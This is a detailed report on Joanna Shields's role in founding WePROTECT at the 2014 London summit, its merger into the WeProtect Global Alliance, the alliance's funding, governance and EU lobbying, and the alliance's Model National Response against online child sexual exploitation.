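# Joanna Shields and the founding of the WeProtect Global Alliance

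## How Joanna Shields started WePROTECT and what the 2014 London summit agreed

WeProtect Global Alliance is an international organisation that works to protect children from sexual exploitation and abuse online. More than 300 governments, companies, charities and intergovernmental bodies belong to it, and since 2020 it has been an independent foundation registered in the Netherlands. One of its two forerunners was WePROTECT, a 2014 British initiative. Joanna Shields, a technology executive who had become an adviser to Prime Minister David Cameron, led WePROTECT's work with internet companies and describes herself as its founder. WePROTECT's first global summit took place in London on 10 and 11 December 2014.

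### The problem in 2013 and 2014

Child sexual exploitation and abuse (CSEA) can happen online or offline. It includes child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means images, videos or other files that depict the sexual abuse of a child. Ernie Allen, who ran the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) for 28 years and later chaired WePROTECT, told a SafeToNet Foundation podcast that police action against the trade in this material had worked before the internet, when most of it was on paper and sent by post.

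NCMEC's CyberTipline, in the United States, receives reports of suspected abuse from companies and the public. Its nearest British counterpart, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), is a hotline that assesses reported imagery and has it removed. According to *PM announces new global action to deal with online child abuse*, a UK government press release for the summit, the IWF processed 51,168 reports in 2013 and had images removed from 13,330 web addresses. By early December 2014, it had processed 70,541 reports that year and had images removed from 27,850 addresses. Removals rose mostly because IWF analysts began searching for CSAM themselves in April 2014, so the doubling is weak evidence of how much the amount of CSAM grew. Shields told the summit that NCMEC had "recently" disclosed a review of 17.3 million images and videos, but *#WePROTECT*, a commentary from the Family Online Safety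 Institute (FOSI), dates that number to 2011.

The main technical defence was hash matching. After an analyst confirms that an image is illegal, software computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and the hotline adds it to a list. A company that holds the list can compare it with the hashes of files on its own service and remove or block any matches, without its staff having to look at every picture. Lester (2015) explains in *Latest technology combating child sexual abuse images online a “game-changer”* that some hashes find only exact copies, while PhotoDNA, a Microsoft technology, also recognises altered ones. Both kinds find only copies of images an analyst has already seen, so they cannot detect a new image or an adult who is talking to a child.

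### From Bebo and Facebook to Downing Street

Shields came to child protection from the technology business. In *#WeProtect Children Online Global Summit*, her speech to the London delegates, Shields (2014) spoke of 25 years helping to build technology companies, among them Google, Facebook, Bebo and AOL. A biography published with *Baroness Joanna Shields OBE, Founder of the WeProtect Global Alliance* (2025), a podcast interview, adds RealNetworks and says that she led the social network Bebo to its sale as chief executive. By April 2014 she was UK Ambassador for Digital Industries. By the summit she was the Prime Minister's Digital Adviser and had just given her maiden speech in the House of Lords. None of these jobs was in child protection, but she could offer the government familiarity with the companies it wanted to influence.

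Cameron began the pressure on those companies in July 2013, when he called on search engines to return no CSAM, and no route to it, for a list of terms that the police considered unambiguous. By his account, Google and Microsoft, which covered 95% of the market, replied that this could not and should not be done. On 18 November he hosted both companies in Downing Street, where they announced that they had done it. Google had changed the results of 100,000 queries worldwide, and both companies now showed warnings to people who typed in the listed terms. Cameron praised the progress but said in the UK government's *PM hosts internet safety summit* that if the search engines failed to deliver, "I will bring forward legislation that will ensure it happens." The UK government's communiqué, *Internet safety summit at Downing Street*, lists Shields among those present and includes Cameron's plan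 for an international summit the following year.

Britain and the United States also agreed that week to form a joint taskforce, according to *VGT board applauds government and industry strides against online child exploitation*, published by ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, which investigates these crimes. They launched it in Washington on 9 December 2013, as the Associated Press reported that day in *US, British governments target online pedophiles*. Mythili Raman of the US Justice Department and Damian Green, the British policing minister, chaired it, and its members came from the FBI, Homeland Security Investigations and the Child Exploitation and Online Protection Centre (CEOP), a British police command. The US Department of Justice's *U.S., U.K. Law Enforcement Launch Task Force to Counter Online Child Exploitation* lists its aims as finding new technical solutions and reducing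 the volume of CSAM online. The police needed engineers to find those solutions, and the British government had already given Shields that part of the work in November, when it named her to lead a group of technical experts from industry.

The group's main event was a developer forum on 20 and 21 May 2014. Experts from 48 technology companies worked with academics and child-protection specialists on the sharing of CSAM and on adults approaching children online for sexual purposes. The UK government's *Child abuse* (2014) gives a timetable of testing over the summer, then plans in October for putting the most viable ideas into use.

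### The summit and what became of its four projects

Delegations from more than 50 countries, 26 technology companies and 10 non-governmental organisations came to Lancaster House in December. Cameron announced measures including a joint unit of the National Crime Agency and GCHQ, the signals-intelligence agency, to pursue the most prolific offenders on hidden networks, and £50 million for a child protection fund. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo would use the IWF's hashes. Google would also share a method for hashing videos, which Yahoo would be the first company to pilot.

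Shields introduced four projects that had come out of the forum, and their later histories are patchy.

IBM, Getty Images and other companies had devised a tool that combined facial recognition with web crawling to help police analyse images faster and identify the children in them. In a September 2015 speech, *Securing children's safety in a digital world*, Shields still listed image recognition for this purpose among the forum's "new concepts and tools". That is the last known public mention of the tool, and it is unclear whether any police force used it.

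Dell and Visa Europe worked on a system that would score the risk of an online conversation and immediately show the score to the young person, who would decide whether to continue. This idea lasted longest. In a 2019 presentation, WeProtect Global Alliance traced two projects to hackathons held in 2014 and 2018. One was Project ANDY, meant to help children judge the risk of a conversation, and the other was an anti-grooming tool then in development with Microsoft. PA Consulting's *Protecting children from online sexual exploitation and abuse* describes what looks like the same line of work, in which AI detects signs of danger in a chat and alerts the child, much as a bank alerts a customer to a suspicious payment. The firm drew up principles for such alerts, which should appear immediately, inside the chat, and only to the child. It tested these principles in a "Concept Demonstrator" but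 names no chat service that had adopted them.

Microsoft was developing a way for young people to report and block sexual images they had taken of themselves, which offenders can use for blackmail. Hotlines, rather than Microsoft, now run services of this kind, such as the IWF's Report Remove and NCMEC's Take It Down. It is not clear whether Microsoft's design influenced either service.

Facebook mainly contributed an account of how it worked to identify victims and catch offenders, and how shared knowledge could help other companies do the same. It presented again at an industry event in September 2015 (Peachment, 2015, *WePROTECT Industry Event 2015 highlights importance of partnerships*). Companies now exchange signals about suspected abuse through Lantern, a programme of the Tech Coalition, an industry body. The coalition says no universal framework for such coordination existed before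 Lantern, which suggests that the 2014 exchange stayed informal.

WeProtect Global Alliance's *2014 WePROTECT Summit, London* lists a slightly different set of four concepts, with browser-level blocking of illegal material in place of Facebook's work. Microsoft, Google and Mozilla had promised only to study whether such blocking was feasible.

### What governments and companies signed

The summit's formal outcome was voluntary commitments. Governments signed one *Statement of Action* (2014), companies signed another *Statement of Action* (2014), and non-governmental organisations made their own commitments. The governments' statement now has 51 signatories: 49 countries, the police organisation INTERPOL and the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. Denmark joined late, by November 2015, according to the list of updates in the UK government's *#WeProtect summit* (2014).

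Governments made more commitments on images and policing than on anything else. Each would set up a national database of CSAM, or a link to INTERPOL's International Child Sexual Exploitation (ICSE) database, and would add material as soon as possible after seizing it. This was meant to help identify victims and to stop officers from spending months looking for a child whom police in another country had already found. Police were to have the technical means to share CSAM and sets of hashes, between national databases and with INTERPOL, by "the indicative date of the end of 2016". By 2015, also an indicative date, each country would dedicate police resources to online abuse, to act on information from abroad and to serve as the contact point for international cases. The signatories would also criminalise the possession, distribution and production of CSAM, supply companies with a secure list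 of hashes as far as their laws allowed, and work towards a reporting mechanism in every country or region.

Sixteen companies signed the industry text: Adobe, Apple, AskFM, BAE Systems, Dell, Ernst and Young, Facebook, Getty Images, Google, Microsoft, PA Consulting, Symantec, Twitter, Vodafone, Visa and Yahoo. They undertook to support efforts to increase the number of hashes in use, help public reporting spread to more regions, continue supporting charities that remove CSAM and developing detection tools, and lend expertise for identifying victims. They would do so "in ways relevant to our different products and services", and the text set no dates or quantities. Four British internet providers (BT, Sky, TalkTalk and Virgin Media) added a more concrete section, which included four years of funding for the Marie Collins Foundation, a charity that helps abused children recover. The only other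 figure they gave was an 87.5% increase in their payments to the IWF, which they had already made in April.

Shields overstated these commitments when she said in 2015 that they "mandate concrete action". Neither text sets a penalty, appoints an inspector, or requires signatories to publish what they have done.

### What the signatories delivered

The promise to share hashes has the best evidence behind it. IWF staff built the list with industry and the Home Office in about six months, and companies began to use it in July 2015. Internet Watch Foundation's *IWF Hash List announcement at Global Summit* (2015), published that November, put the total at just under 19,000 hashes, all of images in the most severe legal category. Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo, the five companies Cameron had named, had each received a single delivery for a seven-week trial. The list did not yet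 cover videos, and the IWF hoped to open it to all its members in 2016. The five companies therefore kept the promise within a year, but on a small scale. The IWF did not report how many matches they found, which would have been the better measure.

Those first hashes came from Britain's new Child Abuse Image Database, which went live at the end of 2014. All British police forces were due to be using it by the end of 2015, and by 2017 it was available to all of them, according to *This is how you stop online exploitation of children*, an article by Rosenstein, the US deputy attorney general, and Rudd, the British home secretary. They wrote that the database had let investigators review one seizure in six weeks that would once have taken at least six months, and that British police had identified 524 victims in imagery in 2016. Britain also set up the joint unit with GCHQ. Ministers are not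 neutral judges of their own programme, but the claims are specific, and Britain clearly did what it had agreed to do on databases.

Few records cover the other 48 countries. In April 2015, INTERPOL (2015) counted 46 countries with direct access to the ICSE database and another 25 in the process of connecting, while its own list of hashes for industry was still a pilot. That count covers INTERPOL's whole membership, and no matching count has been found for the summit's signatories at the end of 2016. Uganda is one of the few countries whose progress can be traced. It was promised a portal for reporting CSAM to the IWF in the summit press release, and the portal was in use by November 2015. The lack of a scorecard later became policy. Allen said that the alliance had promised member countries not to grade them on how they applied its Model National Response, a framework of the capabilities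 a country needs.

### Partnership or law

"This isn't about more laws or more regulation," Shields told the summit. By her account, officials had for years brought new rules to meetings and companies had sent lobbyists to fend them off, and not enough had changed. In her view, governments' instinct was to control technology, but it moved too fast for that, and offenders answered every new measure with new tools. Laws also stopped at national borders, while the biggest platforms had as many users as China had citizens. She thought it made more sense to ask the people who built the products for solutions.

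The Family Online Safety Institute agreed, and its commentary makes the industry case well. It cited PhotoDNA, which Microsoft shared widely, as proof that fierce competitors had cooperated more on CSAM than on almost anything else. Google and Microsoft had also done more on search than Cameron expected. To the institute, this showed that giving companies "an objective, and not a technological mandate" works. It also warned that agreement among so many countries depended on a narrow aim, and would collapse if governments used the same tools against legal pornography or terrorist content.

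The search-engine story is good evidence for letting companies choose the means, but weak evidence for doing without legal pressure. Cameron set a goal and left the method to the engineers, who met it in four months after saying it was impossible, but he had also threatened legislation.

Shields's own language hardened. In her 2018 HuffPost UK article *The Moral Imperative To Act*, she wrote that companies have "a moral imperative not only to act" but to build technology that detects patterns of abuse and systems for passing information to the police. She still proposed "greater collaboration and partnership" as the remedy. In a March 2025 interview, she called for a shared age signal that would follow a child from one platform to the next, and the published summary of the interview criticizes a "regulatory vacuum" online. On her website's *WeProtect Global Alliance* page, she writes that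 the owners of major social media platforms have allowed threats to children to "run rampant".

British policy moved further than Shields did. For some years ministers kept to the voluntary route, and the UK joined Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States in a set of voluntary principles for technology companies, which the alliance agreed to promote. Parliament then passed the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires platforms to assess the risk of child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on their services and act on it, for instance through moderation and working systems for reports and removal, according to Telecompaper's *Ofcom announces stronger online safety rules to protect children*. On 16 November 2026 Ofcom tightened the rules in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). The Internet Watch Foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on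 child sexual abuse imagery* reports that more sites, including pornography services, must use hash matching. Platforms must also remove users who share CSAM, according to the UK government's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026).

Hash matching, which five companies tested voluntarily in 2015, is now a legal requirement for a growing number of services in Britain. Digital Watch's *Ofcom updates enforcement programme on CSAM risks in file-sharing services* describes a file-sharing provider that did not take appropriate measures against CSAM until Ofcom intervened. The provider then redid its risk assessment and adopted hash matching. The legal requirement matters because it reaches companies like this one, which do not send delegations to summits like the one at Lancaster House. The law still relies on work done through voluntary partnership. The IWF built its hash list with volunteers,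 and Ofcom (2026) announced in January that the IWF now has a formal agreement to assist it.

Elsewhere voluntary action remains common. Only nine of the 20 countries on the alliance's Global Taskforce formally oblige technology companies to report abuse, according to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2025* (2025). Of the world's 50 largest content-sharing platforms, 60% publish nothing about how they deal with the sexual exploitation of children. Neither figure proves that voluntary systems fail, because a platform may act without publishing what it does, and a duty to report does not by itself make a company look for abuse. Industry representatives told the assessment's researchers that voluntary reporting can be more agile and responsive, which is plausible given how quickly the hash list came together. But nobody outside a company can check without published information,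 and most of those consulted, across sectors, wanted binding obligations. One interviewee from industry said of safety measures that "as businesses, they often don't do it unless they have to." Shields looks right about where the tools would come from, but she was too hopeful that companies outside the room would adopt them unprompted.

### Who founded WePROTECT

In the 2018 article, Shields wrote, "I founded WeProtect in 2014," and a board page of the WeProtect Global Alliance also calls her "founder of WeProtect". The Alliance's account of its own history in *Who we are* does not mention her and describes WePROTECT as "established by the UK Government". Allen credits Cameron and his government, who launched the initiative at the summit and asked Allen to chair it.

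These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cameron issued the challenge, announced the summit a year ahead and had the authority to invite ministers from 50 countries. Green and Raman ran the taskforce. Shields, a government appointee, led the forum and the projects that brought engineers into WePROTECT, which made it unlike an ordinary intergovernmental meeting. It is fair to call her its founder if that does not imply that it was a private venture or that she created it alone. Her website's broader claim that she founded the WeProtect Global Alliance "while serving the UK Government" is less precise, because the alliance also grew out of the Global Alliance Against Child Sexual Abuse Online, which the European Commission and the US Department of Justice had convened in 2012 and in which she had no known part.

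## From British initiative to independent foundation, 2015 to 2020

### The older alliance

The Global Alliance Against Child Sexual Abuse Online was two years old when Cameron's guests met at Lancaster House. It grew out of an EU–US working group on cyber-crime. According to EUbusiness' *Global Alliance against child sexual abuse online* (2012), the EU's member states endorsed it on 7 June 2012 and the United States did so two weeks later. Cecilia Malmström, the EU commissioner for home affairs, and Eric Holder, the US attorney general, launched it in Brussels on 5 December. All 27 EU states took part. The European Commission's *48 countries worldwide join forces to fight child sexual abuse online* (2012) puts the total at 48 countries, while the US Department of Justice's *Attorney General Eric Holder and High-Level Officials Launch Global Alliance* (2012) puts it at 49. The alliance had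 54 members by its second ministerial conference, in Washington on 30 September 2014.

Those members were states, and they shared four targets: to identify and help victims, to investigate and prosecute offenders, to teach children about the risks, and to reduce the amount of CSAM online. Each government chose its own actions, described its existing work as a baseline, and then reported on its progress. The European Commission publishes these documents by country, including progress reports for 2014 from 45 countries. The form that the Spanish Government filled in that year covered what had become of the measures it had announced in 2013 and what it would do next. Spain's answers included training for 20 officers and plans for more courses. Governments assessed their own progress, but they did so publicly, which the London statements of action did not require.

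The two bodies overlapped. Britain belonged to the EU–US group and reported to it in 2014, the same year it started WePROTECT. Mike Penning, the policing minister, described the Washington conference to Parliament seven weeks before the London summit (Penning, 2014), and FOSI noted that the summit drew on the older group's experience. Both bodies wanted governments to find victims, pursue offenders and remove images, so a government that belonged to both had two sets of commitments on the same subject. The EU–US group had a reporting system and the backing of the EU and the US government, while WePROTECT included companies and charities and had a British promise of funding.

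### The merger

The second WePROTECT summit took place in Abu Dhabi on 16 and 17 November 2015. Theresa May, then home secretary, did not attend because of the Paris attacks, so Shields took her place and opened the summit with Sheikh Saif bin Zayed Al Nahyan of the United Arab Emirates. Shields was by then Minister for Internet Safety and Security, a post shared between the Home Office and the culture department. In her statement to Parliament, May (2015) counted 62 countries and international organisations as signatories, including China for the first time. They agreed to use the Model National Response to guide their national work and to make WePROTECT's advisory board permanent. The board would also take forward a joint proposal from Britain, the United States and the European Commission to merge WePROTECT with the EU–US group.

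November 2015 is therefore the date of the proposal. On 23 March 2016, a UK government press release announced that the three sponsors had "formalised the merger" and that the new board had held its first meeting. Some accounts give May 2016, and Ernie Allen's foreword to WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2018* (2018) gives only the year. March is the better date because it comes from an announcement made at the time by one of the parties. The merger produced a joint membership and a board, but the alliance stayed inside the British government, and its 2018 threat assessment was still published under Crown copyright.

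May and Shields hosted the first board meeting. The press release names Shields as a member and describes the rest only as representatives of charities, technology companies and police forces from Britain and abroad. Allen, who had chaired WePROTECT, also chaired the merged board.

Shields has kept a formal role in the alliance since her government job ended. She spoke at its December 2019 summit, and WeProtect Global Alliance's *WPGA Summit 2019 Full Report* describes her as WePROTECT's founder and as chief executive of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery company. She is now a director of the foundation that runs the alliance. In June 2026, WeProtect Global Alliance's *Governance* page still listed her on its management board and Allen as chair.

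### Where the £50 million went

Cameron had pledged £50 million in London, to be spent over five years on tackling violence against children around the world. According to May, the first £10 million paid for a UNICEF programme against online CSEA in 17 countries. The Fund to End Violence Against Children followed on 12 July 2016. FOSI (2016) described it as a joint effort of UNICEF and the alliance's board. The board had released its own strategy the day before.

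The UK Government's *Minister launches online CSE threat assessment*, from February 2018, gives a different figure of £40 million over four years to the fund. This is probably the rest of the same pledge, since £10 million followed by £40 million over four years would add up to the original £50 million over five. Adding the two announcements together to credit Britain with £90 million would be a mistake.

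There is less evidence of what the money achieved. FOSI expected the fund to pay for programmes to build countries' capacity to fight online CSEA, and contributed its directory of online-safety resources to the effort. May gave the number of countries in the UNICEF programme but no results from it. None of these announcements included money for the alliance's own staff and offices, which it would have to pay for itself once it left the government.

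### Leaving the Home Office

PA Consulting's *Halting online child sexual exploitation and abuse* describes a two-year plan, which the firm designed with board members, to turn the alliance from a Home Office project into a self-sufficient organisation. The plan covered capabilities, governance and fundraising, and tried to preserve the balance between governments, companies, police and charities. Philanthropic money would "guarantee its immediate future". The firm had also signed the companies' statement in 2014 and helped compile the 2018 threat assessment, so its account of the change is not independent.

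The alliance launched as an independent institution in April 2020. Its executive director was, and still is, Iain Drennan, who had led the Home Office's international response to child sexual abuse. The alliance is a *stichting*, a Dutch foundation with a board but no shareholders or voting members, so its member governments and companies do not legally own or control it.

In practice much of the organisation stayed in Britain. The foundation raises the money and passes it to a subsidiary in Tonbridge, Kent, which employs all the staff. At the end of 2023 there were nine full-time employees, none of them in the Netherlands. For 2025 the foundation agreed a budget of about €1.8 million for the subsidiary.

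Two boards govern the alliance. The management board is legally responsible for the foundation and adopts its accounts. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Standard form publication requirement*, a filing for Dutch charities, lists its members as Shields, Drennan, the former bank executive Stuart Davis and Tjipke Bergsma, who joined in December 2025. Members are not paid for serving on it, though Drennan draws a salary from the British company. The larger Global Policy Board, which Allen chairs, meets twice a year to agree strategy and monitor progress.

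### Who belongs

In 2018 the alliance had 82 governments, 20 technology companies and 24 international and non-governmental organisations. Around the time of independence, PA Consulting counted 97 countries, 27 companies, 31 charities and other civil society groups, and eight regional organisations. WeProtect Global Alliance's *2024 year in review* (2025) gives the latest full count, 321 members at the end of 2024, after Morocco became the 103rd government to join. Government membership has grown by a quarter since 2018, while the number of other members has risen about fivefold, from 44 to 218.

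Joining requires little. WePROTECT's participants signed a statement of voluntary commitments, and the alliance does not plan to charge a compulsory fee. In December 2025 its policy board discussed three levels of membership (provisional, core and strategic), with voluntary contributions of money, in-kind help or expertise. The board's published summary, WeProtect Global Alliance (2025), describes a new three-year strategy that shifts emphasis from the "breadth" of membership to the "depth" of engagement. This suggests that many members had done little beyond joining, so the membership figure of 321 may not reflect how many are active.

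### Who pays

The alliance's published accounts for 2022 to 2024 list income by funder. The figures below, in euros, come from its *Annual report 2023* and *Annual report 2024*.

| Funder | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Foundation | 449,679 | 553,829 | 874,068 |
| European Union | 459,726 | 147,222 | 512,602 |
| Thorn | 37,535 | 288,135 | 186,885 |
| Children's Investment Fund Foundation | 194,810 | 285,316 | 63,153 |
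| All others | 170,623 | 314,240 | 385,140 |
| Total | 1,312,373 | 1,588,742 | 2,021,848 |

The UK government is not among the named funders in any of these years, so the alliance did leave the Home Office's budget. It came to depend on a few other funders. Oak, a charitable foundation, supplied 43% of its income in 2024, and the EU supplied another 25%. Technology companies gave little money directly, with Snapchat contributing €49,788.

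WeProtect Global Alliance's *Annual report 2025* breaks down income by type but does not list every donor. The foundation received €1.68 million, 16% less than the year before, and 72% of it came from other non-profit organisations. Government grants fell from €526,755 to €113,772. The alliance drew the same amount, to within a euro, from its EU grant during the year, so the EU was apparently its only government funder. Private individuals, whom the accounts do not name, gave €250,000, about 15% of the total. The policy board now wants to raise £10 million by 2029 and to find at least five new donors a year.

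Several funders help to govern the alliance. Of the 18 seats on the policy board in June 2026, four belonged to organisations that had funded it in 2024: Thorn, Snap, the Children's Investment Fund Foundation and the European Commission. Oak's president had a seat in April 2025 but was no longer on the list a year later, although Oak's current grant runs until 2028. The UK Home Office still had a seat, but no one had yet been named to the American one, which a Justice Department official had held in 2025.

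### The dispute over scanning in the EU

The alliance was soon lobbying in Brussels. A change in EU law on 21 December 2020 threatened to stop messaging companies from voluntarily scanning for CSAM, and the Commission proposed a temporary exemption. Allen recounts in *Defending the privacy of child sexual abuse victims online* that a member of the European Parliament asked the alliance for help in September, and the alliance then lobbied other members, mobilised charities and sought press coverage. It joined the EU's lobby register on 27 October, according to the monitoring site LobbyFacts. Negotiators missed the deadline, Facebook and others stopped scanning in Europe, and reports from the EU to NCMEC's CyberTipline fell by 46% in three weeks. Allen called the alliance "fervently pro-privacy" but asked "whose privacy?", since the children in the images also have a claim to it.

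In May 2022 Ylva Johansson, the home affairs commissioner, proposed a permanent law that could oblige platforms to scan content, including private messages, for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Critics called it "chat control" and warned that scanning encrypted messages would weaken encryption for everyone. In September 2023 Balkan Insight, Le Monde and other outlets published an investigation into the campaign for the law (Stavinoha, Fotiadis and Zandonini, 2023). According to Fortune (2023), the investigation's main finding was that Johansson had coordinated closely with Thorn, an American non-profit that sells software for detecting CSAM and could gain customers if scanning became compulsory.

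The Le Monde text, which the European Press Prize has republished in English, calls the alliance "supposedly independent" and reports that Johansson's department had granted it almost €1 million for a summit in Brussels and for work with police. It also reports that Antonio Labrador Jimenez, a senior official in that department who played a central part in drafting the law, had sat on the alliance's board since July 2020. In July 2022 he briefed the other members on the proposal, and according to notes of the meeting, they "discussed the media strategy of the legislation".

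The alliance did not answer the reporters' questions about its arrangements with the Commission or about how much board members shaped its advocacy. Johansson did not respond to several interview requests, and the Commission refused to release some of its correspondence with Thorn and the alliance. According to the article, Labrador Jimenez was not paid for his seat.

Some of this is less suspicious than it sounds. The Commission had co-founded one of the alliance's two forerunners, so its seat was unsurprising, and Allen had argued for scanning well before the 2022 proposal. The board also included the president of the Dutch hotline Offlimits in April 2025, even though Arda Gerkens, who ran Offlimits until September 2023, told the reporters that "companies pretending to be NGOs" had too much influence on the proposal.

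According to the alliance's own accounts, Thorn was its second-largest funder in 2023. That same year, by its own description, the alliance commissioned research "to support the case for effective and comprehensive EU legislation", followed it up with governments in the relevant capitals, and supported a letter from a coalition campaigning for the law. In May 2024 the Commission agreed a further grant of €498,085. None of this proves that money changed the alliance's position, which it may well have held anyway. But on this subject at least, the alliance was not independent of the law's backers, because while it campaigned for the law, an official who had drafted it sat on the alliance's board and a likely seller of the required software helped to pay its costs.

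The permanent law remains unsettled. On 23 July 2026, EU governments extended the interim rules until 3 April 2028, as Kiorri (2026) reports in *Why is chat control one of the EU's biggest digital rights fights*. Platforms may continue scanning voluntarily, but the rules exclude end-to-end encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal. For now, this arrangement is closer to the stopgap Allen wanted in 2020 than to the law the alliance campaigned for in 2023.

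## What the Model National Response asks of governments

The Model National Response is the alliance's general advice to governments, and participants in the Abu Dhabi summit agreed to follow it. It began in 2015 as a one-page chart, WeProtect Global Alliance's *Preventing and Tackling Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse (CSEA)*. The first part of the chart lists seven "enablers", conditions that make the rest easier: laws in line with the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, enough money and staff, a supportive public, an environment that encourages reporting, a working justice system that is willing to prosecute, cooperation between sectors, and data. The second part lists 21 capabilities in six groups, and the third gives an outcome for each group. For example, trained police, prosecutors and judges should lead to successful investigations and convictions.

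The chart gives each capability only a line or two. In November 2016 the alliance explained the capabilities in 38 pages of guidance with the same title, *Preventing and Tackling Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse (CSEA)* (WeProtect Global Alliance, 2016). The guidance defines each capability, gives the reasons for it, and usually includes examples of good practice and places to find help. It does not prescribe a single approach. It also covers offline abuse, since a country cannot deal with online abuse in isolation.

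The path from enablers to outcomes is plausible, but neither document tests it. It is also partly circular, because the model lists laws and data both as conditions for success and as capabilities to build. A country without working courts or enough money lacks the model's starting conditions.

### The six groups of capabilities

Policy and governance covers leadership, research and legislation. Each country should have a national body, ideally led by the government, in which ministries, police, judges, charities and companies agree on one programme and monitor it. The body should endorse a shared assessment of the threat so the country deals with the worst harm and the largest gaps first. Laws should cover abuse online and offline, allow police to identify offenders, and give companies a "clear safe harbour" for reviewing and reporting suspected material. Countries should also align their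 laws where they can, because offenders may otherwise concentrate on places where children are more vulnerable.

In criminal justice, the police need a dedicated unit to receive reports, turn them into usable intelligence and investigate. WeProtect Global Alliance suggests that officers stay in the unit for at least two years and work alongside child protection professionals, which helps victims give better evidence. Prosecutors and judges need training, partly to understand why an abused child may give inconsistent accounts or be reluctant to take part. After a conviction, a sex offender register, court orders and shared intelligence should limit an offender's opportunities to abuse another child, at home or abroad. Police also need access to image databases, which governments promised in London in 2014.

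Support for victims should start at first contact and continue after any trial, whether or not the child cooperates with the investigation. Some children do not recognise that they are victims, and isolation can lead to depression, self-harm or suicide. Much of this support depends on trained social workers, some of them based in police units. Victims also need compensation and an independent complaints procedure, and therapy should remain available in adulthood because the effects can last that long. Children who cannot talk to their families or to officials can first reach these services through a free, confidential helpline.

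The societal group includes a hotline for reports of CSAM, like the IWF in Britain. Its staff should also refer cases to the police. A national education programme teaches children and adults to recognise abuse and find help. Governments should also let children influence policy, as the UN convention requires, and not consult them only for show. People with a sexual interest in children should have access to treatment and an anonymous helpline before they offend, and convicted offenders should also have treatment. The police, courts and prisons could not cope if a country only pursued people after they had offended.

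The industry capabilities depend mostly on companies. The Model National Response asks them to remove CSAM promptly, because each viewing victimises the child again, and to report it, because abuse mostly happens in private and the internet offers a rare view of it. It also asks them to share detection tools, since they are well placed to foresee how offenders might exploit new technology, and to build child safety into their products. If a foreign host leaves material online, internet providers should block it, though blocking is not a long-term solution. The government's main task is to give companies legal protection when they report material and send it to the authorities. In 2016 the alliance did not insist on regulation, writing that self-regulation "can achieve similar outcomes" when companies cooperate. This was close to Shields's position at the London summit.

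The last group is media and communications. Journalists should protect victims' dignity and anonymity, because careless reporting can harm a child and cause a trial to collapse. Everyone involved should also use the same terms, since police in two countries can misunderstand each other's cases if they use one term for different crimes. The alliance recommends the terms in the Luxembourg Guidelines, which a child protection working group with 18 participants published in June 2016.

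### What 42 countries reported

*Framing the future* (Kaviani Johnson, 2022), a joint review by the alliance and UNICEF, is the main evidence on how governments have used the model. It covered 42 member countries, of which 15 were high-income, 26 middle-income and one low-income. Seventeen governments answered an alliance survey in 2021. For the other 25, UNICEF's local offices answered a similar survey, often together with the government. The review also drew on policy documents, but it included no analysis of laws or court decisions and no questions to victims about their experience.

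| Capability | Countries reporting it |
|---|---|
| Police with a remit for child sexual exploitation and abuse | 42 of 42 |
| Child helpline | 40 of 42 |
| Hotline or reporting portal | 38 of 42 |
| National body across ministries or sectors | 32 of 42 |
| Connection to INTERPOL's image database | 29 of 42 |
| Integrated support for victims | 29 of 42 |
| Active government engagement with industry | 25 of 41 |
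| Support to prevent offending or reoffending | 24 of 41 |
| Government support for ethical media reporting | 23 of 42 |
| Agreed terminology, discussed or adopted | 21 of 42 |

The capabilities most often missing were agreed terminology, support for ethical reporting, programmes to prevent offending, and work with industry. All 17 countries without support for offenders or people at risk of offending were low- or middle-income, and respondents mentioned the "negative optics" of paying for such services. The table omits legislation because Kaviani Johnson could not combine the answers. All 15 high-income countries had criminalised online abuse and the knowing possession of CSAM, but only eight required internet providers to report suspected material. In 22 of the 25 low- and middle-income countries, respondents considered existing laws inadequate.

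A "yes" in this survey could mean very little. Every country had police with the right remit, but in poorer countries the units tended to be short of staff and money. Many countries had not fully put their victim support policies into practice, and a country counted as a "yes" on terminology if it had merely discussed it. A "no" was not always a failing, because some respondents thought that informal coordination avoided "unnecessary bureaucracy", and people in some low- and middle-income countries felt that separate bodies for online abuse deepened an "artificial divide" between online and offline abuse.

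Governments seem to use the model. Of the 39 countries that answered the question, 35 had used it as a reference for good practice, 26 as a basis for policy and 23 as a guide to particular capabilities. Only 15 countries had used it to measure progress. Some adopted it as their national strategy, and Namibia has a task force that coordinates action under it.

The review does not show whether the model makes countries better at protecting children. Kaviani Johnson writes that it was not intended "to evaluate or assess country progress", although its foreword, signed by officials of the alliance and UNICEF, concludes that many nations "have advanced significantly". The review has no baseline from 2015 and no comparison group of countries that did not use the model. Governments also had other reasons to act, such as domestic cases, media interest and treaty obligations. The End Violence fund,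 which Britain had helped to finance, had given 26 of the 42 countries more than US$30 million in total. Most of it paid for building national capacity in line with the model, so the review cannot show how much of any improvement in these countries was due to the framework and how much to the money.

Better evidence would include conviction rates and the number of victims identified, which the 2016 guidance gives as the minimum measures for judging whether laws work. Neither is among the review's main findings. They would need to be interpreted carefully, because they can rise when the police improve or when there is more abuse.

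### The 2022 revision and computer-generated images

WeProtect Global Alliance used the review to revise the model in 2022. The new version has 20 capabilities because it treats removing and reporting CSAM as one. Research moved out of policy and governance and joined terminology in a new group, research and data. Media reporting moved to the societal group, now called "society and culture", and the media group was dropped. The enablers and outcomes stayed the same. *Implementing the MNR*, a guide on the alliance's website, listed the same 20 capabilities in 2026.

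The research and data group is the most useful change. It calls for reliable records from police, courts and social services, so that a government can see whether services reach people and whether they work. Other additions include psychological support for staff who deal with abuse or view images of it, police training in the effects of trauma, and, where appropriate, legal protection for children who consensually share sexual images of themselves.

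Neither the 2016 guidance nor the 2022 revision contains an explicit request for laws on computer-generated imagery, which would include AI-generated CSAM. The 2016 guidance recommended two Council of Europe treaties, the Budapest and Lanzarote Conventions, as benchmarks for criminal law. Both treaties cover realistic images of children who do not exist, but both let a state opt out of at least part of that rule. The 2022 model refers only to "all forms" of abuse. The alliance's glossary in *Framing the future* is clearer, as it defines CSAM to include content "whether real or not real". But a government using only the model could overlook a gap in its law on computer-generated images.

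### Measuring progress in four phases

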